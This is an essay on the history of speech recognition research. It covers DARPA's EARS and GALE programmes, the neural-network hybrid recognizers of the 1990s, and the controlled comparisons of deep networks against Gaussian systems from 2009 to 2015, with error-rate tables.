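By the final year, BBN was hoping for 90% accuracy, according to Speech Technology's *BBN Works to Improve Rapid Foreign Language Processing*. This was within the 90% to 95% that Bergstein had given as the programme's goal for 2010, but below the 95% in Olive's plan. The programme's handbook, Olive, Christianson and McCary's *Handbook of Natural Language Processing and Machine Translation*, doesn't establish how close the teams came. A reviewer quoted by its publisher describes it as a snapshot from the end of the third year.

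### Whether the returns were diminishing

In EARS, each doubling of the recordings removed only one to two points of error, which is fairly good evidence of diminishing returns from data. The evidence about modelling is less clear, because the laboratories made useful changes every year, and Chen and colleagues expected both algorithms and data to bring further improvements.

GALE's first year shows how quickly the old methods could improve on languages that had received less work. IBM's team reduced errors on older Arabic and Chinese test recordings by 42% in six months. The Arabic gains it listed for September 2005 to July 2006 total 7.0 points, including 2.5 from extra recordings, 2.0 from adding the short vowels that Arabic writing normally omits, and 1.5 from a larger vocabulary. Such changes can bring large gains, but only once. BBN's smaller gains in the third phase fit this pattern,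 although they come from another laboratory and other recordings.

In translation, IBM built a model that used the words surrounding each phrase and their grammatical categories. It had 1.6 million phrase pairs, compared with 40 to 50 million in a conventional Arabic system. It scored 0.9 BLEU points higher than IBM's phrase-based system on NIST's 2005 test and 1.7 points higher on the 2006 test. These gains were useful for one modelling project, but far too small to take a system from 75% to 95% accuracy. However, BBN's score on NIST's secret Arabic test rose as fast after 2009 as before, so statistical translation was still improving in the language on which GALE spent most effort.

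Neither programme had a control group, so their results don't show what the money achieved. The EARS progress test was closed to outsiders, and no comparable laboratory worked on the same recordings without DARPA's data and funding. DARPA also didn't give any team the same resources to replace the statistical framework altogether, which would have been the fairest test of whether the framework was the obstacle. GALE's test material changed along with its pass rules, so its passes and failures don't all reflect the same level of difficulty.

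The targets are poor evidence about a plateau. Managers chose a fivefold reduction and 95% accuracy because those levels would make the technology useful, not because earlier results suggested that researchers could reach them. A team could miss such a target while improving faster than the field ever had. For example, a 20% reduction in 2005 would have missed that year's EARS telephone target but outpaced the whole period from 1998 to 2002.

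### Neural networks inside the old systems

Both programmes also funded neural networks, mostly as parts of statistical systems. When EARS began, Speech Technology's *What's New in Government sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reported that the programme had set aside money for methods that departed radically from existing algorithms. Successful ideas would move into the main systems. Morgan and colleagues used this money to train networks that examined up to half a second of sound to estimate which phone the speaker was producing. They converted these estimates into extra features for an ordinary GMM-HMM.

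On the 2004 telephone test, the neural features reduced the error rate of SRI's system from 20.3% to 18.3%, a relative reduction of 9.9%. The benefit lasted as the training data grew. The relative reduction was 10.5% with 23 hours of speech, 10.0% with 64, 7.1% with 200 and 9.9% with 2,000, though the test and the rest of the system also changed. The main drawback was the amount of computation needed for training. The best results required a network that grew in proportion to the data, so doubling the data roughly quadrupled the computation. The largest system used four networks of about eight million parameters each.

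LIMSI's part of the 2004 system included a neural language model trained on 27 million words of transcripts, which reduced the error rate by another 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. IBM's most valuable new technique also had something in common with a neural network. For each frame, it calculated how well 100,000 Gaussians fitted the sound, combined the results with those of neighbouring frames into a list of 700,000 numbers, and used learned weights to turn that list into a correction to the ordinary features. IBM trained the weights by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting them to improve phone accuracy. The technique reduced the error rate by 1.4 points, and Chen and colleagues compared it with the "increasingly successful" neural methods.

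GALE continued this work. Cambridge and LIMSI added neural features to their Arabic and Chinese recognizers, and LIMSI also updated its neural language models. In LIMSI's full system, the new features reduced errors by about 5%. Cambridge found large gains in a recognizer with basic training, but much smaller ones once it added discriminative training and speaker adaptation and combined several systems. A laboratory that tested the networks only by adding them to its best existing system would therefore have seen a modest improvement, and would still have used Gaussians for the final scoring.

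## The neural recognizers of the 1990s and why they lost

The neural features in EARS and GALE grew out of an earlier attempt to replace Gaussians. Around 1990, several laboratories built hybrid recognizers, in which a neural network scored the audio for a hidden Markov model. Deep versions of these hybrids overtook the GMM-HMM about twenty years later. The early hybrids did very well against simple Gaussian systems, but in the 1998 broadcast news evaluation, a leading hybrid's error rate was more than 50% higher than the winner's.

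### The scaled likelihood

The Viterbi search needs the probability of each feature vector y given each state. A neural network trained as a classifier gives the reverse, the probability of each state given y. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that, for every frame, the output for the correct phone moves towards 1 and the other outputs towards 0. Bourlard and C. J. Wellekens proved that a fully trained network of this kind estimates P(state|y). Bourlard and Morgan (1994), in *Connectionist Speech Recognition*, gave a book-length account of the hybrid approach, which uses Bayes' rule to turn the probabilities round:

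**P(y | state) / P(y) = P(state | y) / P(state)**

P(state) is the share of training frames that belong to the state. The left side, called the scaled likelihood, is the probability the search needs divided by P(y). Because P(y) is the same for every state at a given frame, dividing by it can't change which path scores highest.

Suppose the sound "s" makes up 6% of the training frames and "zh", the sound in the middle of "measure", makes up 0.1%. For one frame, the network outputs 0.60 for "s" and 0.03 for "zh". Dividing each output by the sound's frequency gives scaled likelihoods of 0.60 / 0.06 = 10 and 0.03 / 0.001 = 30. The search therefore receives a score three times higher for "zh", even though the network's output is 20 times higher for "s". The division is correct because most of the network's preference for "s" reflects how common that sound is, which the dictionary and language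 model already account for, so the recognizer would otherwise penalize rare sounds twice.

The network had two advantages over Gaussian mixtures. First, it could take several neighbouring frames as input. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012) explains that Gaussian mixtures had difficulty with such long lists of numbers. Second, the network learned only what separates one sound from another, while ordinary Gaussian training tries to describe each sound completely, including details that don't help distinguish it from others.

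### Half the errors on a small task

In *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (1994), Renals, Morgan and colleagues tested both methods in the same recognizer, SRI's Decipher. The task was to recognize naval database queries with a 1,000-word vocabulary. Their network had 234 inputs (nine frames of 26 features each), about 1,000 hidden units and 69 outputs, one per phone, with just over 300,000 weights in total.

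They first compared the hybrid with a simplified Gaussian system that also had one model per phone, regardless of the neighbouring sounds. On the February 1991 test, the Gaussian system had a word error rate of 11.0% and the hybrid had 5.8%. The hybrid had more parameters, but this explains only part of the difference, because a smaller network with as many parameters as the Gaussian system had an error rate of about 8.0%.

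The full version of Decipher had over 3,000 phone models for different contexts. The table compares it with the hybrid, which still had 69 phone models, and with a system that combined both systems' scores.

| Test | Hybrid, no context | Gaussian, full context | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | 5.8% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| September 1992, first set | 10.9% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| September 1992, second set | 9.5% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

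The full Gaussian system did better on all three tests, though with far more parameters. Renals and colleagues put the ratio at 35 to 1, but their chart only goes up to 6 million parameters, which would imply a ratio of at most about 20 to 1. Adding the network's scores to the full system removed 16% to 24% of its errors. So a laboratory with one of the better recognizers of 1994 already had good evidence that a neural network could improve it, at least on this small task.

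### ABBOT in the shared evaluations

Tony Robinson of Cambridge University used a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden layer's output back into itself at the next frame, so its scores can depend on everything since the start of the recording. Robinson's (1992) hybrid for the naval task ran in real time on a workstation with an added signal-processing board.

Its successor, ABBOT, competed in the same US government evaluations as the leading Gaussian systems. *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system* (Hochberg, Renals and colleagues, 1994) describes the version entered in the newspaper test of November 1993. *The 1995 ABBOT LVCSR System for Multiple Unknown Microphones* (Kershaw, Robinson and Renals) covers the 1995 entry, and *Transcription of Broadcast Television and Radio News* (Cook, Kershaw and colleagues) covers the 1996 entry. Hybrids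 therefore had repeated chances to beat the Gaussian systems on equal terms, and researchers in the field could hardly have overlooked them.

For the 1998 broadcast news test, the Cambridge group worked with ICSI and the University of Sheffield. *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes their system, which combined recurrent networks, each with about 80,000 parameters, with a larger network that had a single hidden layer of 8,000 units and about 2.5 million parameters. By Young's figures, a typical large Gaussian system had 4 to 26 million parameters.

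The hybrid had error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% on the two halves of the test, according to *Broadcast News*, a set of project slides by Ellis (1998). Robinson and colleagues later wrote that the system made some 30% more errors than the best ones, but the gap was closer to 54% when measured against the winning 13.5% that Pallett and colleagues recorded. The gap was smaller when computing time was limited to ten times real time. A later version of the hybrid had error rates of 22.0% and 22.9% in that category, about 40% above the best result of 16.1%.

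### Context-dependent states

The obvious way for a hybrid to match the Gaussians' thousands of tied triphone states was a network with thousands of outputs, but Renals and colleagues considered this impractical because the network would become extremely large. Hybrid builders split the probability into two factors instead:

**P(phone, context | y) = P(phone | y) × P(context | phone, y)**

The existing network computed the first factor, and a smaller addition computed the second. Franco and colleagues (1994) found in *Context Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation* that a factored network made 28% fewer errors on average than their earlier hybrid without context. The same reduction on the February 1991 test would lower the error rate from 5.8% to about 4.2%, close to but still above the full Gaussian system's 3.8%. The 1998 broadcast news system also used factoring, with 676 context-dependent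 phones, while large Gaussian systems had 5,000 to 10,000 tied states.

*Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012) reports that factored hybrids beat GMM-HMMs on some tasks, but only by small margins. The hybrids also couldn't use many of the techniques developed for tied states. Yu and colleagues add that researchers long assumed, wrongly, that a network couldn't model thousands of triphone states accurately.

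Missing context is therefore a well-supported explanation for the hybrid's defeat on the naval task, where it led until the Gaussian system gained context models. But it can't fully explain later results, because in 2011 a network with context-dependent, tied-state outputs but only one hidden layer barely beat a GMM-HMM on telephone calls.

### Speaker adaptation

Robinson and colleagues blamed much of their 1998 deficit on the lack of any adaptation to the speaker or the acoustic conditions. The standard method, maximum likelihood linear regression, takes a little speech from a new speaker and computes a transformation that shifts thousands of Gaussian means at once. It relies on each mean describing a typical sound, so it doesn't apply to a network's weights, which have no such interpretation. Builders of hybrid systems could continue training the network on the new speaker's voice, but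 they had no method as convenient.

In an experiment described in his slides, Ellis tested how much matching networks to speakers could help. He trained one network on women's voices, one on men's, and a larger one on both. The larger network had an error rate of 32.1%. Choosing between the three automatically for each stretch of speech lowered it to 30.5%, and choosing the best one with hindsight would have lowered it to 28.7%.

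However, adaptation probably accounts for less than half of the gap. In the 1995 telephone test, the best result with speaker adaptation had about 14% fewer errors than the best without it. A similar reduction would have lowered the 1998 hybrid's error rate from about 21% to 18%, still far from 13.5%. Robinson and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen to work on other things, so the hybrid lacked adaptation partly because of their priorities and partly because of a weakness of neural networks.

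### Discriminative training

Hybrids were trained discriminatively from the start, but the Gaussian baseline in the 1994 comparison was not. Some of the hybrid's early advantage may therefore have come from discriminative training rather than the network itself. That part of the advantage would disappear once Gaussian systems also had effective discriminative training.

Discriminative training can't explain the result of 1998. At least one leading Gaussian group tried it for that year's news test and got no overall improvement. The clear gains came a few years later, in systems such as Cambridge's of 2002. Discriminative training better explains why hybrids didn't return in the 2000s. By the time of GALE, it was one of the refinements that made neural features much less useful to Cambridge's recognizer.

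### Slow machines and parallel training

Renals and colleagues needed one to two days to train their network of 300,000 weights on only 3,990 sentences, using a special machine with 16 signal-processing chips. They estimated that such machines did the main calculations about 100 times faster than an ordinary workstation, which would have needed three to seven months for the same training.

Dahl and colleagues point out that Gaussian training was much easier than network training to spread over a cluster of ordinary computers. Gaussian training computes weighted averages over all the recordings, so 50 computers can each process a fiftieth of them and add up the results at the end of a round. The hybrid builders updated the network's weights after every frame, and each update had to start from the result of the previous one. They could divide the arithmetic within a single update among several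 chips, but only on purpose-built hardware. The machine that trained the recurrent networks had 28 chips and so little memory that the networks could have no more than 256 feedback units.

Dahl and colleagues wrote after their own neural system had succeeded, and they give no training times for Gaussian systems. But the hybrid builders' reports from the 1990s support their account. When EARS provided 2,000 hours of telephone speech, a Gaussian laboratory could add computers, while a hybrid laboratory faced a much steeper increase in training time if it enlarged its network in step with the data.

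### Shared tools and habits

The Gaussian laboratories were improving a common design, so an advance at one was often useful to the others. Robinson and colleagues write that replacing the Gaussians led them to develop new methods for several other parts of the recognizer. They wrote two search programs and developed new ways to learn pronunciations and to estimate how reliable each word was, which was work that a Gaussian laboratory didn't have to do. Some of it exploited strengths of the network. For example, their search could skip sounds to which the network gave a very low probability, which typically removed over 60% of the search with little or no loss of accuracy.

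According to Dahl and colleagues, researchers turned away from hybrids around 1999 partly because they wanted to use the field's latest techniques without building replacements for them. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since nobody measured how much extra work the lack of shared tools caused. Hybrids did use some of the field's existing tools. Renals and colleagues had fitted their network into SRI's existing recognizer, and the 1998 hybrid used another Cambridge group's program to divide the news broadcasts into segments.

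### Ellis and Morgan's scaling study

Some researchers, including some who built hybrids, doubted that a network with one output per phone could make use of large amounts of speech. To test this, Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, varied network size and the amount of training data together. In the same kind of experiment, Robinson and colleagues trained 16 networks, one for every combination of four hidden-layer sizes (500 to 4,000 units) and four amounts of broadcast news (9 to 74 hours). The error rate fell over the whole range as long as network size and training data increased in step.

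The table shows how the 1998 system's main network grew, with results from Ellis's slides. The last column gives results for that network combined with the recurrent ones. These error rates can't be compared directly with the official ones, because the trials used only part of the 1997 test recordings, a simpler system and a faster, less thorough search. With the full search, the largest combination had an error rate of 25.4%.

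| Hidden units | Training speech | Training time | WER alone | WER combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 hours | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

Each step up in size removed about a tenth of the network's own errors. The last gain was somewhat larger than size alone would have produced, because the researchers had also improved the phone labels on the training frames by then.

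Ellis and Morgan also asked how best to use a fixed amount of training time. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of frames times the number of weights, so a laboratory can train a large network on a little speech or a small network on a lot in the same time. They found that about 25 frames per weight worked best. With four times as much computing, a laboratory should therefore double both the network and the data. They were surprised by how well such a simple network did, but they also found diminishing returns from doubling the largest systems.

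The study answered the doubt about large training sets, at least up to 142 hours. But it gave laboratories that used Gaussian systems little reason to switch, because it compared neural networks only with each other, and the best of them was still well behind the leading Gaussian systems.

### Tandem features

The neural features in SRI's EARS system followed the tandem approach. A network estimates phone probabilities, as in a hybrid, but an ordinary GMM-HMM then uses them as extra features. A related method takes its features from a narrow hidden layer, called a bottleneck, instead of from the network's outputs.

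Tandem systems removed most of the hybrid's practical disadvantages. The Gaussian part kept its tied states, speaker adaptation, discriminative training and software, so a laboratory could test a network without giving up anything that already worked. Dahl and colleagues note that many later tandem systems trained their networks on more than 1,000 hours of speech, which means large networks were in regular use well before deep hybrids appeared.

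Tandem systems may also have delayed the return of the hybrid. Their networks typically had one output per phone, because the Gaussians modeled context. Researchers working on them therefore had little reason to test whether a network could score thousands of tied states directly.

### What a 1990s laboratory could have built

The 21-day run of 1998 gives a rough idea of how much training was possible. It used about 32 million frames and 2.5 million weights, and Robinson and colleagues put the total at about 10¹⁵ weight updates. The estimates below assume the same speed, the same number of passes through the data and enough memory.

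Simply enlarging the one-layer network would not have been enough. If each doubling of the network and its training data had kept removing a tenth of the whole system's errors, cutting the error rate from 21% to 13.5% would have taken about four doublings. That would have required 2,300 hours of transcribed news and 256 times the computation, or nearly 15 years on the same machine. This estimate is optimistic, because Ellis and Morgan observed diminishing returns.

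Researchers in the 1990s could have trained networks with thousands of tied-state outputs. A network with 2,000 hidden units and 5,000 outputs has about 10.5 million weights, and training it on 37 hours of speech would have taken a little over three weeks. But with only one hidden layer, it would probably have roughly matched a Gaussian system at best, as such a network did in 2011.

The 1998 machine could also have trained a modest deep network. The first deep hybrid for a large vocabulary, around 2010, used only 24 hours of speech and 761 tied states. A network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units and 761 outputs would have had about 5 million weights, and the 1998 machine could have trained it on that much speech in under two weeks. Yu and colleagues reached much lower error rates on telephone calls with a larger network, which had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and 9,304 outputs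 and was trained on 309 hours of speech. Training it on the 1998 machine would have taken about three and a half years.

The smaller deep network was held back mainly because researchers didn't know how to train it and had little reason to try. Dahl and colleagues say that standard training made it hard, though not impossible, to benefit from more than two hidden layers. They overcame this with a method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 2006 for pre-training, which sets the weights one layer at a time before the main training begins. Yu and colleagues later found a simpler, workable alternative that used ordinary labelled speech and added one layer at a time. A laboratory could in principle have tried this in the 1990s.

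Each attempt would have taken two or three weeks, so few laboratories could have continued through the early failures. The first versions would probably also have had higher error rates than the Gaussian systems, and Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan had asked the field in 1996 to tolerate such increases. A group that persisted in the late 1990s might have shown that depth helped on a small task, but it could not have trained a network large enough to repeat the telephone results of 2011.

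## Controlled comparisons in speech, 2009 to 2015

In 2011, a Microsoft team replaced the Gaussians in a telephone speech recognizer with a deep neural network and kept the training speech, language model and search the same. The error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. The team's best Gaussian-based recognizer had already reached 18.6%, but it was trained on over six times as much speech and decoded the calls several times.

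### Phone recognition in Toronto

The work began on a small task, recognising phones in TIMIT, a collection of sentences read aloud. Researchers score it by phone error rate, which counts wrong phones as WER counts wrong words. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained networks on 462 speakers and tested them on 24 others. The networks took 11 frames as input and estimated the probabilities of 183 states, three for each of 61 phones. Each phone had the same three states whatever phones surrounded it.

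Before the usual training, they pre-trained each layer without labels. The program fed in the frames, switched hidden units on or off with probabilities given by the current weights, and reconstructed the input from the hidden units. It then computed the hidden units again from the reconstruction and changed each weight by

**Δw_ij = ε × (average of v_i h_j on real data − average of v_i h_j on reconstructions)**

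Here v_i is an input unit, h_j is a hidden unit and ε is a small step size. The rule strengthens a connection if its two units are active together more often on real speech than on reconstructions. The outputs of each trained layer became the inputs of the next. The researchers then trained the whole network on labelled frames.

The paper's best network had a phone error rate of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result it lists, a relative reduction of only 6%. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the error considerably, but with four or more layers the test error stayed between 23% and 24%.

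Gaussian systems were improving on TIMIT too. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) lists a discriminatively trained triphone GMM-HMM with an error rate of 21.7%. By then a network had reached 20.7%, partly because it used the energies in the frequency bands directly. Gaussian systems needed these energies processed to make them less correlated, and using the processed features raised the network's error rate by 1.7 points. *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues, 2010) reports 20.5% for a network with a more elaborate first layer. The networks' lead on TIMIT was therefore only about one percentage point.

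### Voice search and context-dependent outputs

Dahl and colleagues were the first to use a deep hybrid successfully with a large vocabulary, on spoken searches for businesses from Microsoft's mobile search application. They trained a GMM-HMM and a deep hybrid on the same 24 hours of speech, with the same 761 tied triphone states. Queries averaged about two words, so the researchers measured the share of queries that each system got completely right. The GMM-HMM got 63.8% right and the deep hybrid got 69.6%, a 16% reduction in wrong queries.

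Their Gaussian baseline was reasonably strong. With ordinary training on 24 hours of speech, it got 60.4% of queries right. An earlier system had reached 62.9% with 130 hours of transcribed speech and about 2,000 hours of recordings that users had confirmed by clicking on a result. The two systems may have differed in other ways, but nearly 90 times as much speech had apparently raised accuracy by only 2.5 points. With the same 24 hours as the baseline, discriminative training added 3.4 points and the deep network another 5.8.

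The choice of outputs improved accuracy the most. On the development recordings, a network with one hidden layer got 59.3% of queries right when its outputs were phone states without context, and 68.1% when they were tied triphone states. The best GMM-HMM got 65.5%. Increasing the number of hidden layers from one to five added only 2.2 points, more than half of which came from the second layer. Builders of hybrid systems in the 1990s had considered thousands of outputs impractical, and this experiment suggests that avoiding them made their systems much less accurate.

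### The telephone experiment

Seide, Li and Yu then applied the method to telephone calls, using 309 hours of Switchboard speech and 9,304 tied states. Later in 2011, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, by Seide, Li and colleagues, reported how much each part of the system contributed.

"Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks" (2011) compared a neural network hybrid with a discriminatively trained GMM-HMM that had 40 Gaussians per state. More Gaussians had not helped in the first stage of training, so the baseline wasn't artificially small. The hybrid differed only in using a network to score the audio, with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. Both systems decoded the calls once, without adapting to the speaker. On Fisher calls from NIST's spring 2003 test, the network reduced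 the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, about a third. It also made 22% to 28% fewer errors on four other kinds of recording, including voicemail and teleconferences.

The team's best multi-pass adaptive GMM-HMM had an error rate of 18.6% on the same calls. It was trained on 2,000 hours of Fisher speech, used 72 Gaussians per state, adapted to the speaker in several ways and combined the outputs of several recognizers. Seide and his co-authors also cite published error rates of around 17% to 18% on similar recordings, from systems trained on the same amount of speech.

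The reduction from 27.4% to 18.5% shows how much better the network was than Gaussians at scoring the audio, because the researchers held nearly everything else constant. The error rate of the best transcripts fell only from 18.6% to 18.5%, because the leading laboratories had long used more speech and several passes. The network roughly made up for having about 1,700 fewer hours of speech and none of the extra processing.

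The best older systems may even have been more accurate. IBM's 2004 recognizer had an error rate of 16.1% on the whole 2003 test. These Fisher calls are only half of that test, and IBM's rate on them alone could be higher or lower, so the comparison isn't exact.

### When both systems adapted to the speaker

The network's advantage was smaller when both systems used speaker adaptation. On the Switchboard part of the Hub5 2000 test, adaptation reduced the GMM-HMM's error rate from 23.6% to 20.4%, but an early version of the network improved only from 17.1% to 16.4%. The network therefore made 20% fewer errors than the GMM-HMM with adaptation, compared with 28% fewer without it. Seide and his co-authors concluded that the network had already learned to ignore much of the variation caused by the length of a speaker's vocal tract, so correcting for it separately helped less.

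They still claim in their conclusion that errors fell by over 30% relative to a GMM-HMM with this correction. But they report error rates of 21.5% for that system and 16.1% for their final network, which is a reduction of 25%. The network's error rate is the same with or without the correction.

With full speaker adaptation, the final network had error rates of 16.9% on the Fisher calls and 15.5% on Hub5 2000, about 9% lower than those of the team's 2,000-hour GMM-HMM. This was the clearest sign that the new method could beat the team's best older system as well as a simpler one, even when trained on less than a sixth as much speech.

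### What each part of the network contributed

The table shows how the team built up the final system, starting from a network with one hidden layer. All the networks had the same 9,304 outputs.

| System | Parameters | WER, Hub5 2000 Switchboard | WER, 2003 Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM-HMM | 29.4 million | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| One hidden layer, no neighbouring frames | 43.6 million | 26.0% | 29.4% |
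| With five frames on each side | 45.1 million | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 45.1 million | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| With updated frame labels | 45.1 million | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| With two thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 million | 16.1% | 18.5% |

Without neighbouring frames, the one-layer network made 10% more errors than the Gaussian system. Adding five frames on each side removed 14% of the network's errors, leaving it with slightly fewer than the Gaussian system. Gaussian systems could also use neighbouring frames, but according to Seide and his co-authors, they improved only about half as much.

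Rearranging the same number of parameters into seven layers removed another 24% of the errors. Each layer computes new features from the outputs of the one below, so later layers can combine patterns that earlier layers have already found, while a single layer has to find and combine them in one step. Making the single layer wider helped less than adding layers. With 16,000 units, it still had an error rate of 22.1%, although it would have had about 156 million weights, more than three times as many as the seven-layer network.

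The next improvement came from better training labels. The team had used a GMM-HMM to assign each training frame to a state. Relabeling the frames with the trained network and then retraining reduced the error rate to 16.4%. Removing the smallest weights and training further reduced it to 16.1%.

Adding layers soon brought little benefit, however. Networks with nine and eleven layers both had error rates of 17.0%, compared with 17.1% for seven. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports that nine layers of about 2,000 units did as well as five layers of about 3,000. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) concludes that total size mattered more than depth and that three to five layers were enough. These results are compatible with the 2011 experiment if the important change was from one hidden layer to several.

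Hinton and his co-authors attributed most of the gain to neighbouring frames and tied-state outputs, but the largest reduction in the telephone experiment came from depth. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the telephone team added depth after the neighbouring frames, and the 24% may partly come from using those frames better. Nobody in these experiments tested a deep network without neighbouring frames. The table also can't show how much tied-state outputs helped, because every network in it had them.

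### Pre-training

Pre-training had revived interest in deep networks, but it mattered much less than the early papers suggested. On telephone calls, networks with two or three hidden layers had error rates nearly two percentage points higher without pre-training. With seven layers, the difference was only 0.3 points. The researchers think the method's approximations introduced errors that built up from layer to layer.

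The simpler alternative, adding one layer at a time with labelled speech, worked best when the training at each step was brief. With seven layers, its error rate was about 0.3 points lower than the original method's. Hinton and colleagues later wrote that training from random weights also worked much better than people had thought, if researchers chose the scale of the weights carefully and had plenty of labelled speech.

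Labelled speech was also far more useful than unlabelled speech. In the voice search experiments, doubling the unlabelled speech used for pre-training from 24 to 48 hours raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 69.8%. Labelling the extra speech and using it in the main training raised it to 71.7%.

### Speakers in both training and test data

After the first telephone results, the team learned that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part of Hub5 2000 also appeared in the training data, though in different recordings. A recognizer that had learned those speakers' voices would have an unfair advantage. The GMM-HMM was trained on the same speech, but a large network might have fit individual voices more closely.

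The Fisher calls are a good check because none of their speakers were in the training data. The network removed 33% of the errors there and 32% on Hub5 2000, and nearly every change to the system had a similar relative effect on both tests. The speaker overlap between Hub5 2000 and the training data therefore doesn't explain the network's lead, though it may have made all the Hub5 2000 error rates somewhat too low.

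It could also affect later results on that test. Saon and colleagues cite one laboratory whose error rate on the Switchboard part rose from 14.3% to 15.0% when it added Fisher calls to its training data, while its error rate on CallHome fell from 26.0% to 23.0%. The original Switchboard data may have suited the Switchboard test speakers unusually well, and adding other voices may have diluted that advantage.

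### Four groups and five tasks

Researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM wrote the 2012 article. The table gives their results as sentence error rates for voice search and word error rates for the other tasks.

| Task | Speech for training the network | GMM-HMM | Deep hybrid | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls (2003 Fisher) | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | about a third |
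| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Microsoft voice search | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The four groups probably had not all chosen weak baselines. Google's baseline for voice input was its full production model, whose Gaussians had been trained on much more speech than the network had. In the other four rows, both methods used the same amount of training speech.

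The gains were smallest on YouTube and broadcast news, the only two of the five tasks where the GMM-HMMs adapted to each speaker. This fits the telephone results, in which adaptation helped the GMM-HMMs more than the network. But the systems differed in other ways too. The YouTube network had 1,000 units in most of its layers to keep the computation manageable, and the broadcast news network was trained on 50 hours of speech.

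The early broadcast news result also left much room for improvement. Within about a year, improvements to the network had cut the error rate on the same test to 15.4% with the same amount of speech, according to *Improvements to deep convolutional neural networks for LVCSR* (2013). The paper used a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at neighbouring frequencies, so it can recognize a sound even if a speaker's voice shifts it slightly up or down. Its error rate was lower than the 16.0% of IBM's adapted GMM-HMM, which was trained on 430 hours, more than eight times as much speech.

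### What graphics processors contributed

Neural networks repeat the same simple arithmetic on large tables of numbers, which suits graphics processors. Dahl and colleagues found that training was about 30 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one. Their best voice search system took four days to train and would otherwise have taken about three months. Hinton and colleagues put the speed-up at between 10 and 100 times.

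The telephone-speech network took about 30 days to train even on graphics processors. If the 30-fold speed-up held here, an ordinary processor would have needed about two and a half years. Graphics processors therefore made that experiment practical and let researchers vary the depth, outputs and training method in the smaller experiments.

The GMM-HMM couldn't have matched these gains by using more computing power on the same speech. Adding Gaussians hadn't helped with 309 hours of speech, and a much wider one-layer network hardly helped either. Faster hardware was valuable because the deep network could make good use of it. Spreading the work over many machines remained difficult, and even a second graphics processor in the same computer made training on telephone speech only 25% faster.

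Even without a graphics processor, the five-layer voice search system recognized speech faster than real time. It took 0.67 seconds to process a second of speech, compared with 0.54 seconds for the Gaussian baseline. With a graphics processor, it took 0.17 seconds.

### The record from 2011 to 2015

IBM brought the error rate on the Switchboard part of Hub5 2000 down to 10.4% in 2014 and 8.0% in 2015. Its networks adapted to speakers in several ways, including an extra input of 100 numbers that described the voice. IBM didn't publish results without adaptation, so the effect of adaptation on these error rates is unknown. In Microsoft's final system, adaptation had removed 4% of the errors on this test and 9% of those on the Fisher calls.

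IBM's ordinary deep network, trained on 262 hours of speech, had an error rate of 11.9%. This was almost a quarter lower than the 15.5% Microsoft achieved in 2011 with a similar kind of network and at least as much speech. Different laboratories built the two systems, but one likely reason for the improvement is sequence training, a form of discriminative training that judges whole utterances instead of separate frames. In Saon and colleagues' later experiments, it reduced the error rate of an ordinary deep network from 11.7% to 10.3%. Researchers had developed this kind of training for Gaussian systems, so part of the progress after 2011 came from applying older ideas to deep networks.

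The 2014 result came from combining an ordinary network with a convolutional one, each of which had an error rate of nearly 12% on its own. The table lists the improvements that lowered the rate from there to 8.0%.

| IBM system | WER |
|---|---|
| Ordinary and convolutional networks, about 300 hours (2014) | 10.4% |
| Same types of network, 1,975 hours and more outputs | 9.6% |
| Recurrent and convolutional networks, trained together | 9.3% |
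| Larger n-gram language model | 8.8% |
| Language model that groups words into classes | 8.4% |
| Neural language model added (2015) | 8.0% |

Better language modelling accounts for 1.3 points of the last year's 2.4-point improvement, including 0.1 or 0.2 from a more thorough search. The neural language model contributed only 0.4 of those 1.3 points. Extra speech and larger output layers contributed about 0.8 points, and the change in network design only about 0.3.

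With 7.5 times as much speech, the ordinary network's error rate fell from 11.9% to 10.3%, or about 5% fewer errors with each doubling of the data. In the EARS experiments, BBN's GMM-HMM had also made about 5% fewer errors with each doubling, and IBM's about 6% fewer. The comparison is rough because the tests were different and IBM also doubled its network's outputs, to 32,000 or more, as it added speech. But it suggests that neural networks lowered the error rate for any given amount of speech without greatly changing the percentage reduction from adding more.

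The larger output layers may help explain why the networks could still use so much speech. Saon and colleagues had seen no benefit from more than about 10,000 states in their Gaussian systems. They suggest that each state needed enough speech of its own to estimate its Gaussians, while all of a network's outputs share the features in its hidden layers. With 2,000 hours of speech, increasing the outputs from 16,000 to 32,000 reduced the error rate from 12.0% to 11.7%, but 64,000 outputs gave 11.9%.

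### How sudden the break was

The drop in error rates looks sudden when researchers compare two simple recognizers trained on the same speech, but much more gradual when they compare the best systems on the same recordings.

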